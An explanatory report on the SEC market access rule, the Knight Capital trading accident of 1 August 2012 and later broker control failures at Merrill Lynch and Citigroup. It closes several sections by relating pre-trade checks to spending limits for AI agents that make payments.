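# Pre-trade risk checks after the Knight Capital loss and what they suggest for AI agents' spending limits

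## How automated orders reach a market and what the 2010 rule requires

A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order to buy or sell must pass before it reaches a market. Since 2011, brokers in the United States have had to run such checks on the orders they send to stock exchanges and similar venues. The requirement comes from Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The industry calls it the market access rule, and it is best known because the broker Knight Capital broke it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), cost the firm more than $460 million. Designers of AI systems that pay or trade on someone's behalf now face a similar problem and can look to Knight for lessons,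 but understanding the case requires some knowledge of how an order reaches a market.

### Orders, positions and whose money is at risk

Only members can send orders directly to a stock exchange, and only brokers can be members, so investors need a broker to trade there. Brokers are formally called "broker-dealers" because they may trade for themselves as well as for customers. They also make up most of the subscribers to alternative trading systems, which are electronic venues that match buyers and sellers outside the exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for the rule, put the number of brokers with this kind of access at 1,295.

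An order is a firm offer to trade, for instance to buy 100 shares at no more than $20 each. The broker sends it electronically to a trading venue with its market participant identifier, a code that shows which member is responsible for the order. Once a seller accepts, the buyer holds a position, a quantity of shares whose value rises and falls with the price. A trader can also sell shares they do not yet own, which creates a short position that loses money when the price rises. A program called a router often splits a customer's large order, the parent order, into smaller child orders and sends them to venues that can fill them.

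US rules in 2011 normally allowed up to three business days for payment after a trade. Until a customer pays, the broker is responsible for the trade and must pay if the customer doesn't. The broker therefore gives the customer credit even when it makes no loan. Capital is the broker's own money, which it puts at risk when it trades for itself. The market access rule contains both words, and the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) uses "credit" for customers' trading and "capital" for the firm's own. Both kinds of limit must limit exposure, which is the value of positions already held plus the value of orders sent but not yet filled or cancelled. Unfilled orders count because anyone in the market can accept them, often within milliseconds, and the broker cannot then refuse.

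### Naked access

By 2010 many large customers placed orders themselves using a broker's identifier, rather than asking the broker to place them. Under "direct market access", the order still passed through the broker's computers. Under "sponsored access", the customer's machines connected directly to the venue, bypassing the broker's systems. If no one else filtered the order either, the industry called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access.

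Customers had sensible reasons to want sponsored access. Every computer in an order's path adds delay, and some strategies depend on tiny differences in speed. Firms with secret strategies also preferred not to show their orders to a broker that traded too. Commissions were lower, and several customers trading under one identifier could together reach the volume at which an exchange cut its fees. The SEC's proposal cited press reports of estimates by the research firm Aite Group that sponsored access made up 50 percent of average daily US share volume and naked access 38 percent. These are second-hand figures from one firm. A Nasdaq executive quoted in the same proposal thought sponsored access might exceed 15 percent of volume on that exchange, which is still a lot of trading.

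The broker was already legally responsible for everything done under its identifier. Exchange rules made it accept that responsibility, and industry regulators had published advice on controls, most of it optional. But under naked access the broker had no means of acting on the responsibility. It might not know what its customer was doing, and some brokers took the customer's word that controls were in place. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro, in her *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* (2010), compared this to lending your car to a friend without a licence and letting the friend drive alone.

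The SEC calculated how fast such an arrangement could go wrong. In its example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the program starts repeating orders and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The proposal also listed real accidents. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan, who meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen, entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen, and the firm expected to lose at least $225 million. On 30 September 2008 erroneous orders from a single participant pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93 percent. Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008 and about 1,600 in 2009. These cases are limited evidence about naked access, because Mizuho's was a typing error at a broker's own desk and nothing in the proposal ties the Google orders to a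 sponsored customer. They do show that bad orders reached markets regularly and by more than one route, which fits the breadth of the rule the SEC later wrote.

In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker, trading through it, far exceeded its credit limits. Southwest had set the limits, and the exchange sent it alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the day ended. Southwest could claim that it had limits, but not that they could stop a transaction or that stopping one would prevent the harm.

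### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of the rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines market access as trading on an exchange or alternative trading system as a member or subscriber. A broker that trades only its own money therefore has market access too. The SEC could have confined the rule to sponsored customers, but it chose the wider definition because, in its view, the same risks arise whenever a broker uses its membership. A rule against naked access alone would not have covered Knight's faulty orders, which came from its own router.

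Paragraph (b) contains the general duty. The broker must "establish, document, and maintain" a system of controls and supervisory procedures that is "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of market access, and it must keep a written description of the controls. The phrase "other risks" is broad. In its case against Knight, the SEC relied on paragraph (b) to fault the firm's procedures for installing new software and responding to incidents, though the rule mentions neither.

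Paragraph (c)(1)(i) requires the broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for itself, with finer thresholds by sector or security "where appropriate". The broker's system must reject any order that would take total exposure past a threshold. That total must include orders sent as well as completed trades, because a fast program can run up exposure too quickly for the broker to wait for executions. The law firm WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* explains that the SEC softened this requirement slightly in the final version, letting a broker in appropriate cases use a reasonable model to discount orders that the market has not yet filled.

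To catch mistakes, paragraph (c)(1)(ii) requires the broker's system to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC gave the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, just as both versions of Mizuho's order came to 610,000 yen, so a cap on an order's stated value would have missed both mistakes. Comparing the order's price with the market price catches them. But a thousand small orders at sensible prices can each pass a price test, and then only the running total required by (c)(1)(i) or a test for duplicates will stop them.

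Paragraph (c)(2) covers compliance with other rules. The system must block orders that break any requirement that applies before entry, such as a trading halt or the restrictions on short selling, and orders for securities that the broker or the customer is barred from trading. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of every execution. These reports are the only part of (c) that operates after a trade, and they can inform a decision to halt trading.

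Paragraph (d) puts all these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Schapiro was concerned about customers who, in effect, police themselves. The broker may use tools from an outside supplier if that supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust them. After the public comments, the SEC added one exception, which lets a broker hand specific checks under (c)(2) to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The first broker must keep the financial checks under (c)(1) and remains responsible for all the controls.

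Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls regularly. At least once a year, the broker must also review its market access business and document the result. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with paragraphs (b) and (c) and that the review took place. Paragraph (f) lets the SEC grant exemptions.

### What "reasonably designed" leaves open

Those two words qualify nearly every duty in the rule, but the text sets no dollar figure, maximum order size or permitted distance from the market price. According to WilmerHale, the SEC's reason was that a broker with only retail customers may need quite different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. SEC staff say a broker should be ready to show why it picked a threshold, how the figure "meaningfully limits" its exposure and how it keeps the figure under review. A threshold so high that no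 plausible accident could reach it would presumably fail that test.

Because the standard concerns design, a firm can violate it before losing any money. The SEC dated Knight's violation to "no later than July 14, 2011", more than a year before the router failed. By the same logic, a single bad order that gets past a sound system should not count as a violation, though the firm would have to defend its system while attention was on the accident.

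Some lawyers objected from the start to how much the rule left open. Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets* predicted that the controls would cost more than the SEC expected. The law firm also thought the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, could use the rule "as a wedge" in examinations and enforcement to widen what counts as reasonable. It called the chief executive's certificate a "troubling precedent" because the executive vouches for the controls themselves as well as the process of reviewing them.

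The prediction about FINRA seems partly right. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists, among firms' weaknesses, thresholds set at levels unreasonable for the firm's business, but the text of the rule gives no standard for judging what is unreasonable. Other weaknesses on the list are much more basic, and citing them hardly seems like regulatory overreach. Some firms had no record of why they chose their limits, and some had no adequate procedure to make sure that a temporary change to a limit expired.

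### Before Knight and after

The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, and on 3 November 2010 the SEC (2010) announced its adoption by a unanimous vote. This was almost two years before the Knight accident, though many people think the rule was a response to it. The proposal also came before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices, which Schapiro cited when the commissioners met to vote.

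The rule took legal effect on 14 January 2011, and brokers had until 14 July 2011 to comply. In June 2011, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* extended the deadline to 30 November 2011 for the credit and capital threshold provision and for all requirements concerning bonds and other fixed-income securities. Trade associations had asked for more time, writing that many brokers did not have threshold controls of the required type and that building them could be complex. By contrast, the SEC had supposed in its original proposal that traditional brokers and own-account traders would often satisfy much of the rule with their existing controls. Knight's router failed eight months after the last of these deadlines.

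After the loss, the SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls, including the automatic link between firm-wide thresholds and order entry. FINRA issued guidance on supervising algorithmic trading (Regulatory Notice 15-09), and a later notice (16-21) announced that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms would have to register. It also describes firms that test their controls periodically and base the chief executive's certificate on the results.

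The SEC staff's 19 answers date from April 2014 and are not binding, since the Commission neither approved nor disapproved them. They are useful mainly where the rule's text gives little detail. The staff count a market maker's quotes (the standing offers of a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell) as orders, so a quoting program needs the same checks as an order router. A manual check is enough for a paper order that a floor broker fills by hand, but the check must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute the trade.

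Some systems let a forbidden order out and then immediately try to cancel it, or scramble it so that the venue cannot process it. In one answer, the SEC staff rejected both methods because the rule requires the broker to prevent such orders from entering the market. An order that has entered may execute before the cancellation arrives.

Under another answer, a broker may raise a threshold that has blocked an order if the circumstances justify it, provided that the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records its reasons. A third answer narrows the meaning of "aggregate" in a customer's aggregate credit limit. Only orders in securities that go to exchanges or alternative trading systems must count toward the limit. Futures, swaps and trades with dealers elsewhere need not count, although the broker should consider them when it sets the limit. A customer with a $5 million limit can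 therefore stay within it on exchanges and alternative trading systems while running up much larger debts in other markets.

AI agents raise the same questions for ordinary payments. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions for a person or firm, and agents can now pay, buy and trade. The agent's owner is in roughly the same position as the sponsoring broker in 2009, because the agent acts in the owner's name and with the owner's money, and can act many times before anyone looks. The obvious safeguard is a spending limit, a cap on what the agent may pay per payment, per period or in total. Its designer has to settle many of the questions the SEC faced with credit thresholds, such as whether payments still under way count against the limit and whether the agent itself can change it. Price checks are harder to apply to agents, because a broker can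 compare an order with a public quote for the same share, but many of the things an agent might buy have no such quote.

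## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

In 2011 and 2012, Knight Capital accounted for about ten percent of all trading in shares listed on US exchanges. It filled orders for retail brokers and traded with its own money as a market maker. The fullest account of the accident is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. The firm's own statements match the SEC's account of the main events but differ on some of the consequences.

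### An old function that could not stop

The fault was in SMARS, a high-speed router that handled roughly one percent of US trading in listed shares. SMARS received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to outside venues to fill them. It had once used a function called Power Peg for some of this work. A counter in Power Peg tracked how many shares the child orders had executed, and Power Peg stopped sending them when the total reached the size of the parent order.

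Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers that handled live orders. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another application. The move disabled the counter for Power Peg, which could still send orders but could no longer detect when it had sent enough. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The defect did no harm for seven years because nobody turned Power Peg on.

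The New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, meant to attract individual investors' orders to the exchange, was due to begin trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved it on 3 July. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The router would use the new code for any order that carried a certain flag (a yes-or-no marker). Knight reused the flag that had formerly turned on Power Peg instead of creating a new one. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server, and Knight meant to delete it during the same installation.

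Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Knight did not ask a second technician to check the work. Unlike other groups at the firm, the SMARS group had no written procedures for installing code. Without the new code, the eighth server still held Power Peg and would start it whenever an order arrived with the flag set to "yes".

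Knight could have missed a server without a large loss. If it had chosen a new flag, that flag would not have activated Power Peg in the old code, and the eighth server would presumably have ignored the flag or rejected the order. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled each order and stopped. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the accident and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. Although these precautions are easier to identify in hindsight, neither required anyone at Knight to foresee this particular accident, and both would have taken little work.

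### The warnings before the market opened

Knight had about an hour and a half to find the mistake before the market officially opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for the new program that they wanted to trade before the opening. SMARS began to process these orders, and from about 8:01 a.m. until the opening, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

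Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault once the trouble started. The SEC thought a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the accident. That seems fair, but it assumes the staff would have understood them. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, and an employee who did remember it might have taken the word "disabled" to mean that nothing was wrong.

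### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

When the market opened, the seven servers with the new code handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Suppose it received a customer's order to buy 300 shares and sent out child orders for 100 shares each. After three had executed, another part of Knight's system recorded the parent order as filled. But that information did not reach SMARS, and Power Peg's own counter no longer worked, so the server kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Knight had to keep the shares bought beyond the customer's 300.

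Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS. Those checks could not catch this error because it arose later, inside the router, and the customers' orders were genuine.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders from customers led to more than 4 million executions, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. On average, each parent order produced nearly 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, averaging roughly 100 shares each. When the SEC proposed the market access rule in 2010, its example of a runaway program assumed 1,000 orders a second for two minutes. The SEC press release on the Knight case gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order refers to "millions" of orders and 4 million executions. The two counts can differ because one order can execute in several parts or not at all.

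### The repair that spread the fault

Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, on a monitoring screen that could not stop orders. They could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the account that collected them also held positions from other sources. Knight had no procedure telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while SMARS continued to trade.

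In one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code gave the flag its harmless meaning. Without it, the servers responded to the flag as they had before 2003, so further customer orders started Power Peg on them too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but its order does not give the time of the removal or estimate how much it added to the loss.

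Like Knight, at least one other firm caused a new problem while trying to fix an old one. Researchers interviewed more than 30 people in the industry for the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), and one firm told them about two runaway algorithms. Someone correcting the code behind the first had introduced the bug that caused the second. A failed repair is much less costly if the firm has already disconnected the system, which Knight had not done.

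### What Knight was left holding

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. The opposing positions partly protected Knight against a rise or fall in the whole market, but not against changes in the prices of the individual stocks, which its own trades had already pushed in the wrong direction. Together the positions came to $6.65 billion, more than four times the $1.4 billion of shareholders' equity it had reported for September 2011.

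Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explained that Knight probably lost money because its buying drove up the prices of many stocks and it then had to sell the shares for less. On its short positions, Knight would have sold at prices that its own orders had pushed down and bought back at higher ones. The eventual loss was about 7 percent of the value of the positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute that the router ran.

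Knight could not simply cancel its mistaken trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro called the event "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), but credited reforms made after the 2010 flash crash with limiting its impact. Circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply, and clear rules had determined which trades the exchanges could cancel. Those rules gave certainty to the people who had traded with Knight, but left Knight with almost all of its mistaken trades.

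### Effects on other traders

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume during the 45 minutes and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The SEC noted that some other traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Traders selling a stock that Knight was buying benefited.

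The effects lasted longer than the accident. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, compared stocks according to the positions Knight built up in them. Stocks that Knight bought heavily rose by about 4 percent during the accident, and those it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, but large investors such as funds paid more to trade for more than a week. One measure of this cost is the gap between the price when a fund decides to buy and the price it ends up paying. Knight's orders had nothing to do with news about the companies, so it is easier to attribute these changes to the orders.

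Knight said that its clients "were not negatively affected by the erroneous orders". That may be true of the customers whose orders it was filling, but the statement does not cover everyone else who traded those stocks that week.

Many of the faulty orders also broke the rules on short selling. A broker must mark every short sale as such, and must first borrow the shares or have good reason to think that it can. Knight's router sold large amounts of stock that Knight did not have, without meeting either requirement, so the SEC added two violations to its case.

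### Why two figures for the loss are in use

On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012), the parent company, announced that it had closed the entire erroneous position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". The press widely reported this figure, and the Chicago Fed still used it in October.

The higher figure first appeared in the company's quarterly results on 17 October, when Knight Capital Group (2012) put the total at $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* treated this total as a replacement for the earlier estimate. The SEC's "over $460 million" is consistent with it, although the SEC described that sum as a loss on the positions alone. The better figure for the loss on the positions is $457.6 million, which also appears in Knight Capital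 Americas' *Statement of Financial Condition*, the audited accounts of the subsidiary that sent the orders. Further legal bills raised the total, which Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives as $468.1 million including legal and professional costs.

### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss was almost as large as the $467.6 million in cash that Knight had held at the end of 2011. Knight's shares fell by 32 percent on the day of the accident and by 63 percent the next day, losing about three quarters of their value in total. Three large retail brokers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, temporarily stopped sending it orders. Knight acknowledged in a quarterly filing, excerpted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), that there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business.

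Knight relied on very short-term funding that its lenders could withdraw at any moment. On 6 August, five days after the accident, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that a group of financial firms would invest $400 million. Jefferies, which had designed the deal, was one of the investors. Others included the investment firm Blackstone, the trading firm GETCO and TD Ameritrade, one of the customers that had stopped sending orders.

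The investors received preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, well below Thursday's closing price of $2.58. Full conversion would give them about 73 percent of the company, so existing shareholders would lose most of their ownership. The stock exchange's rules would normally have required a shareholder vote on such a deal, but Knight used an exception for firms in financial danger because it needed the money before the market opened that morning (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

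A US broker must always hold a minimum amount of net capital, roughly the money it could raise quickly after paying its debts. Knight said its brokerage subsidiaries had met this requirement "at all times", but the SEC listed "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the accident. Both may be right if the firm came close to the minimum without falling below it. The SEC did not charge Knight with breaking the net capital rule.

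In December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with GETCO, one of its rescuers. The two firms combined as KCG in July 2013, and Virtu Financial bought KCG four years later for about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017).

The SEC imposed the $12 million penalty in October 2013, when Knight's brokerage subsidiary already belonged to KCG. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the cost of the accident. Much of the SEC's case concerned Knight's failures in the year before the accident, including inadequate reviews and a defective annual certificate from the chief executive.

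### The warning in October 2011

Knight had a smaller, broadly similar accident in October 2011. It had used test data over a weekend to practise recovering from a disaster, and one of its market-making desks was still using that data when trading began on Monday morning. The desk's system automatically offered to buy and sell real shares at prices based on the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

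The firm responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to the disaster recovery checklist. These changes were sensible, but they all concerned the system or the exercise that had just gone wrong. Knight did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. It also built nothing to detect whether its other systems were using out-of-date data. The SEC criticized Knight for reacting "narrowly", with changes meant to keep the exact same problem from happening again.

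Knight had lost $7.5 million through a mistake with test data, so it was natural for the firm to start with the test data, and nothing about the episode pointed to SMARS in particular. But the accident had shown that a Knight system could trade on invalid data until somebody noticed. The market access rule already required controls against erroneous orders in general, and its first deadline had passed three months before the accident.

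Knight's reviews under the rule had a similar weakness. Before the July 2011 deadline, its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. The staff did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Listing existing controls is a poor way to find missing ones, and this list was also incomplete. Knight's written description of its controls did not include the desk that had used the test data until July 2012, the month before the router failed.

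The controls below are those that the SEC found missing, or present but unable to stop the orders.

| Control | State on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Second technician's check of newly installed code | Missing |
| Retest of old code after a change to it | Missing |
| Automatic error e-mails about SMARS | Working, but not connected to any alert |
| Comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Missing |
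| Price limit of 9.5 percent from the market price | In place, but not applicable to the 212 orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | In place, but blind to orders not yet filled |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | In place, but not connected to order entry |
| Firm-wide capital threshold with an automatic block on orders | Missing |
| Screen for monitoring positions | In place, but not connected to order entry |
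| Procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned | Missing |
| Procedure for responding to a serious incident | Missing |

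## Checks on each order or payment: price, size, duplicates and approval

Knight's 9.5 percent price limit was one of the simple tests that brokers run on each order before it goes to market. These tests are the main defence against typing errors, and most of them need only the order itself and a market price. When an order fails a test, the system can either refuse it with a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or show a soft warning, which the trader can dismiss before going ahead.

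### Five tests for a single order

The limits in this table are invented examples.

| Test | What the system compares | What it refuses | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | Number of shares with a fixed limit, or with the stock's usual daily volume | 600,000 shares when the limit is 10,000 | Many small orders |
| Maximum value | Shares multiplied by price with a limit in dollars | $50 million when the limit is $5 million | Many small orders; a price and a quantity typed in each other's place |
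| Price tolerance | The order's price with the current market price | An order to buy at $30 when the market price is $20 | Any number of orders at sensible prices |
| Duplicates | The order with other recent orders | The eleventh identical order in one second | Repeats that differ slightly in size or price |
| Message rate | Orders and cancellations per second with a limit | Everything above 500 a second | One enormous order; a faulty program that runs slowly |

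A maximum order size works only if it suits the instrument being traded. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, recommends different limits for different instruments. It also recommends refusing any order for an instrument that has no limit, so that if someone forgets to set one, trading in that instrument is blocked. The size check should run again whenever a trader changes an order. Otherwise a trader could enter an order for 100 shares and then raise it to 100,000 unchecked.

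Price and value checks work poorly on market orders, which are instructions to the broker to trade at the best available price and don't specify one. A price check has no order price to compare, and a value check must take a price from a market data feed. If the feed fails, the value check fails too, unless the system refuses orders it cannot value.

Duplicate orders are hard to define because routers often send nearly identical orders in normal business. A router that fills an order for 100,000 shares in lots of 100 sends 1,000 nearly identical child orders. A duplicate check has to allow these and still catch a malfunctioning router.

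Citigroup's London broker lost its duplicate test without knowing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator of banks and large investment firms, fined the broker and described the failure in its *Final Notice* (2024). In January 2021, staff asked to have some checks removed from a router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's tests for duplicates, volume and price. In May, one customer's order produced 1,066,493 child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2:45. At that rate, the orders would have taken about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about ten minutes when the exchange noticed it. Citigroup's monitoring staff missed it because the disabled test sent no alerts.

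A limit on messages per second doesn't depend on what the orders contain, so it can catch faults that nobody foresaw. But it must be high enough to allow the busiest moments of ordinary trading, and a program can do a lot of damage without exceeding it.

### Why Knight's price limit did not help

Knight based its price limit on the best prices quoted nationwide when its router, SMARS, received a parent order. A buy order could be priced at most 9.5 percent above the lowest offer, and a sell order at most 9.5 percent below the highest bid. If the lowest offer was $20, the limit for a parent buy order and its child orders was $21.90.

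The SEC found that the limit did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, in which an exchange sets a stock's first price of the day. All 212 parent orders that started Power Peg were of this kind. The SEC did not explain the exemption in its order. Quotes are often sparse before the opening, so a limit tied to them would presumably have blocked many good orders.

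Even without the exemption, the limit would have helped only late and in some of the stocks. Each child order was small and priced close to the market, so no sensible limit on size, value or price would have blocked it. The price limit would have taken effect only after Knight's buying had pushed a stock up by 9.5 percent. At least 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent, and in those the limit might have stopped the router from buying at even higher prices. By then, however, Knight would already have held a large position bought on the way up.

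A limit on message rate might not have worked either. The trades averaged about seven a second for each parent order over the 45 minutes. The combined rate was far higher, but a broker of Knight's size needed a high firm-wide limit. A duplicate test on orders leaving SMARS would have been more likely to work, because Power Peg kept sending orders for the same stock in the same direction. The most reliable check would have compared the shares already traded with the size of the parent order, which requires a running total across orders.

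### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch had the right kinds of checks, but senior managers had set many of the limits so high that they stopped almost nothing. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a law blog's summary of the case, lists four hard blocks, on the number of shares, the value, the price and duplicates. In July 2011, the limits for most orders from the desk serving large institutions were $250 million and at least 5 million shares, and for some orders the share limit was 25 million.

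Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). A single order could therefore equal about 63 days of trading. After the SEC began its investigation, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. The firm had probably never needed the old limits if it could do business with ones 500 times lower.

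The SEC counted at least 15 occasions from late 2012 to mid-2014 when Merrill's orders disrupted the market. The best documented came on 17 May 2013, with less than a minute of trading left. A Merrill trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, then worried that part of it was stuck and entered a second order for 150,000 with instructions to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01, according to Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, a reprint of the exchanges' announcement. The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

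A limit based on daily volume might not have caught this order. The first order, for 400,000 shares, was only about 12 percent of Anadarko's average daily volume, and the two orders together were about 16 percent. An order of that size is reasonable when spread over a whole day but far too large for the last few seconds of trading.

Speed was also the problem in two of the other cases. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. The price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. In April 2013 someone used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 percent. Both customers wanted to trade that many shares. A limit of 50,000 shares on the parent order would have stopped both mistakes, but it would also have blocked the same orders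 with the right instructions. A low limit on the child orders that go to market and a higher one on the parent makes more sense.

Merrill reviewed its controls periodically but, like Knight, checked only that they were working as expected, not whether the limits were low enough to be useful. Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule, and paid the exchanges another $3 million. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

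### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, describes what happened to those orders.

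| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Refused by hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

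Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders, and lost $48 million. An index of large European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

The controls stopped $255 billion of the $444 billion, but the remaining $189 billion was still more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. Citigroup sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion, largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. Without that choice, the losses could have been much larger.

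Citigroup's hard blocks applied only to the individual orders within a basket, and rejected any order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders could therefore reach almost $700 billion without triggering the value limit. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of the whole basket since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire basket. A limit of 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume would also have stopped it, but London applied that limit only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

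London did have a soft warning for baskets worth more than $100 million. That threshold was well chosen, because the mistaken basket triggered the warning and the intended $58 million basket would not have. But the warning appeared in a single pop-up with 710 other messages. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the basket warning was near the bottom. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among the 711 messages and described the rest as soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

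Scrolling down might not have helped much, because a market data feed had failed and the warning about the basket's total value gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is Citigroup's term for the value of a basket). The same failure had already led the trader to misread the order screen. The system multiplied a default price of minus one by 58 million units and displayed a value of -58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million and took this as confirmation. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

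The trader then clicked "OK" on a short final confirmation window that correctly showed the total as about $196 billion. The length of the list is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the accident. Someone who has just checked an order and believes it is right may not read even a brief, accurate summary.

The FCA fined the broker £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London, cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the 95 percent volume limit to orders handled by its algorithms.

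### Missed errors and refused good orders

A lower limit catches more errors but also refuses more good orders. Because errors are rare, most of the orders that even an accurate test refuses will be good. Suppose a broker handles 10 million orders a day and 10 of them are mistakes. A test that catches 9 of the mistakes and refuses one good order in 10,000 will refuse about 1,000 good orders, so fewer than one refusal in a hundred will be correct. The test can still be worthwhile if each mistake would cost millions and each refusal takes only a phone call to resolve. But people who see the refusals will learn to expect false alarms.

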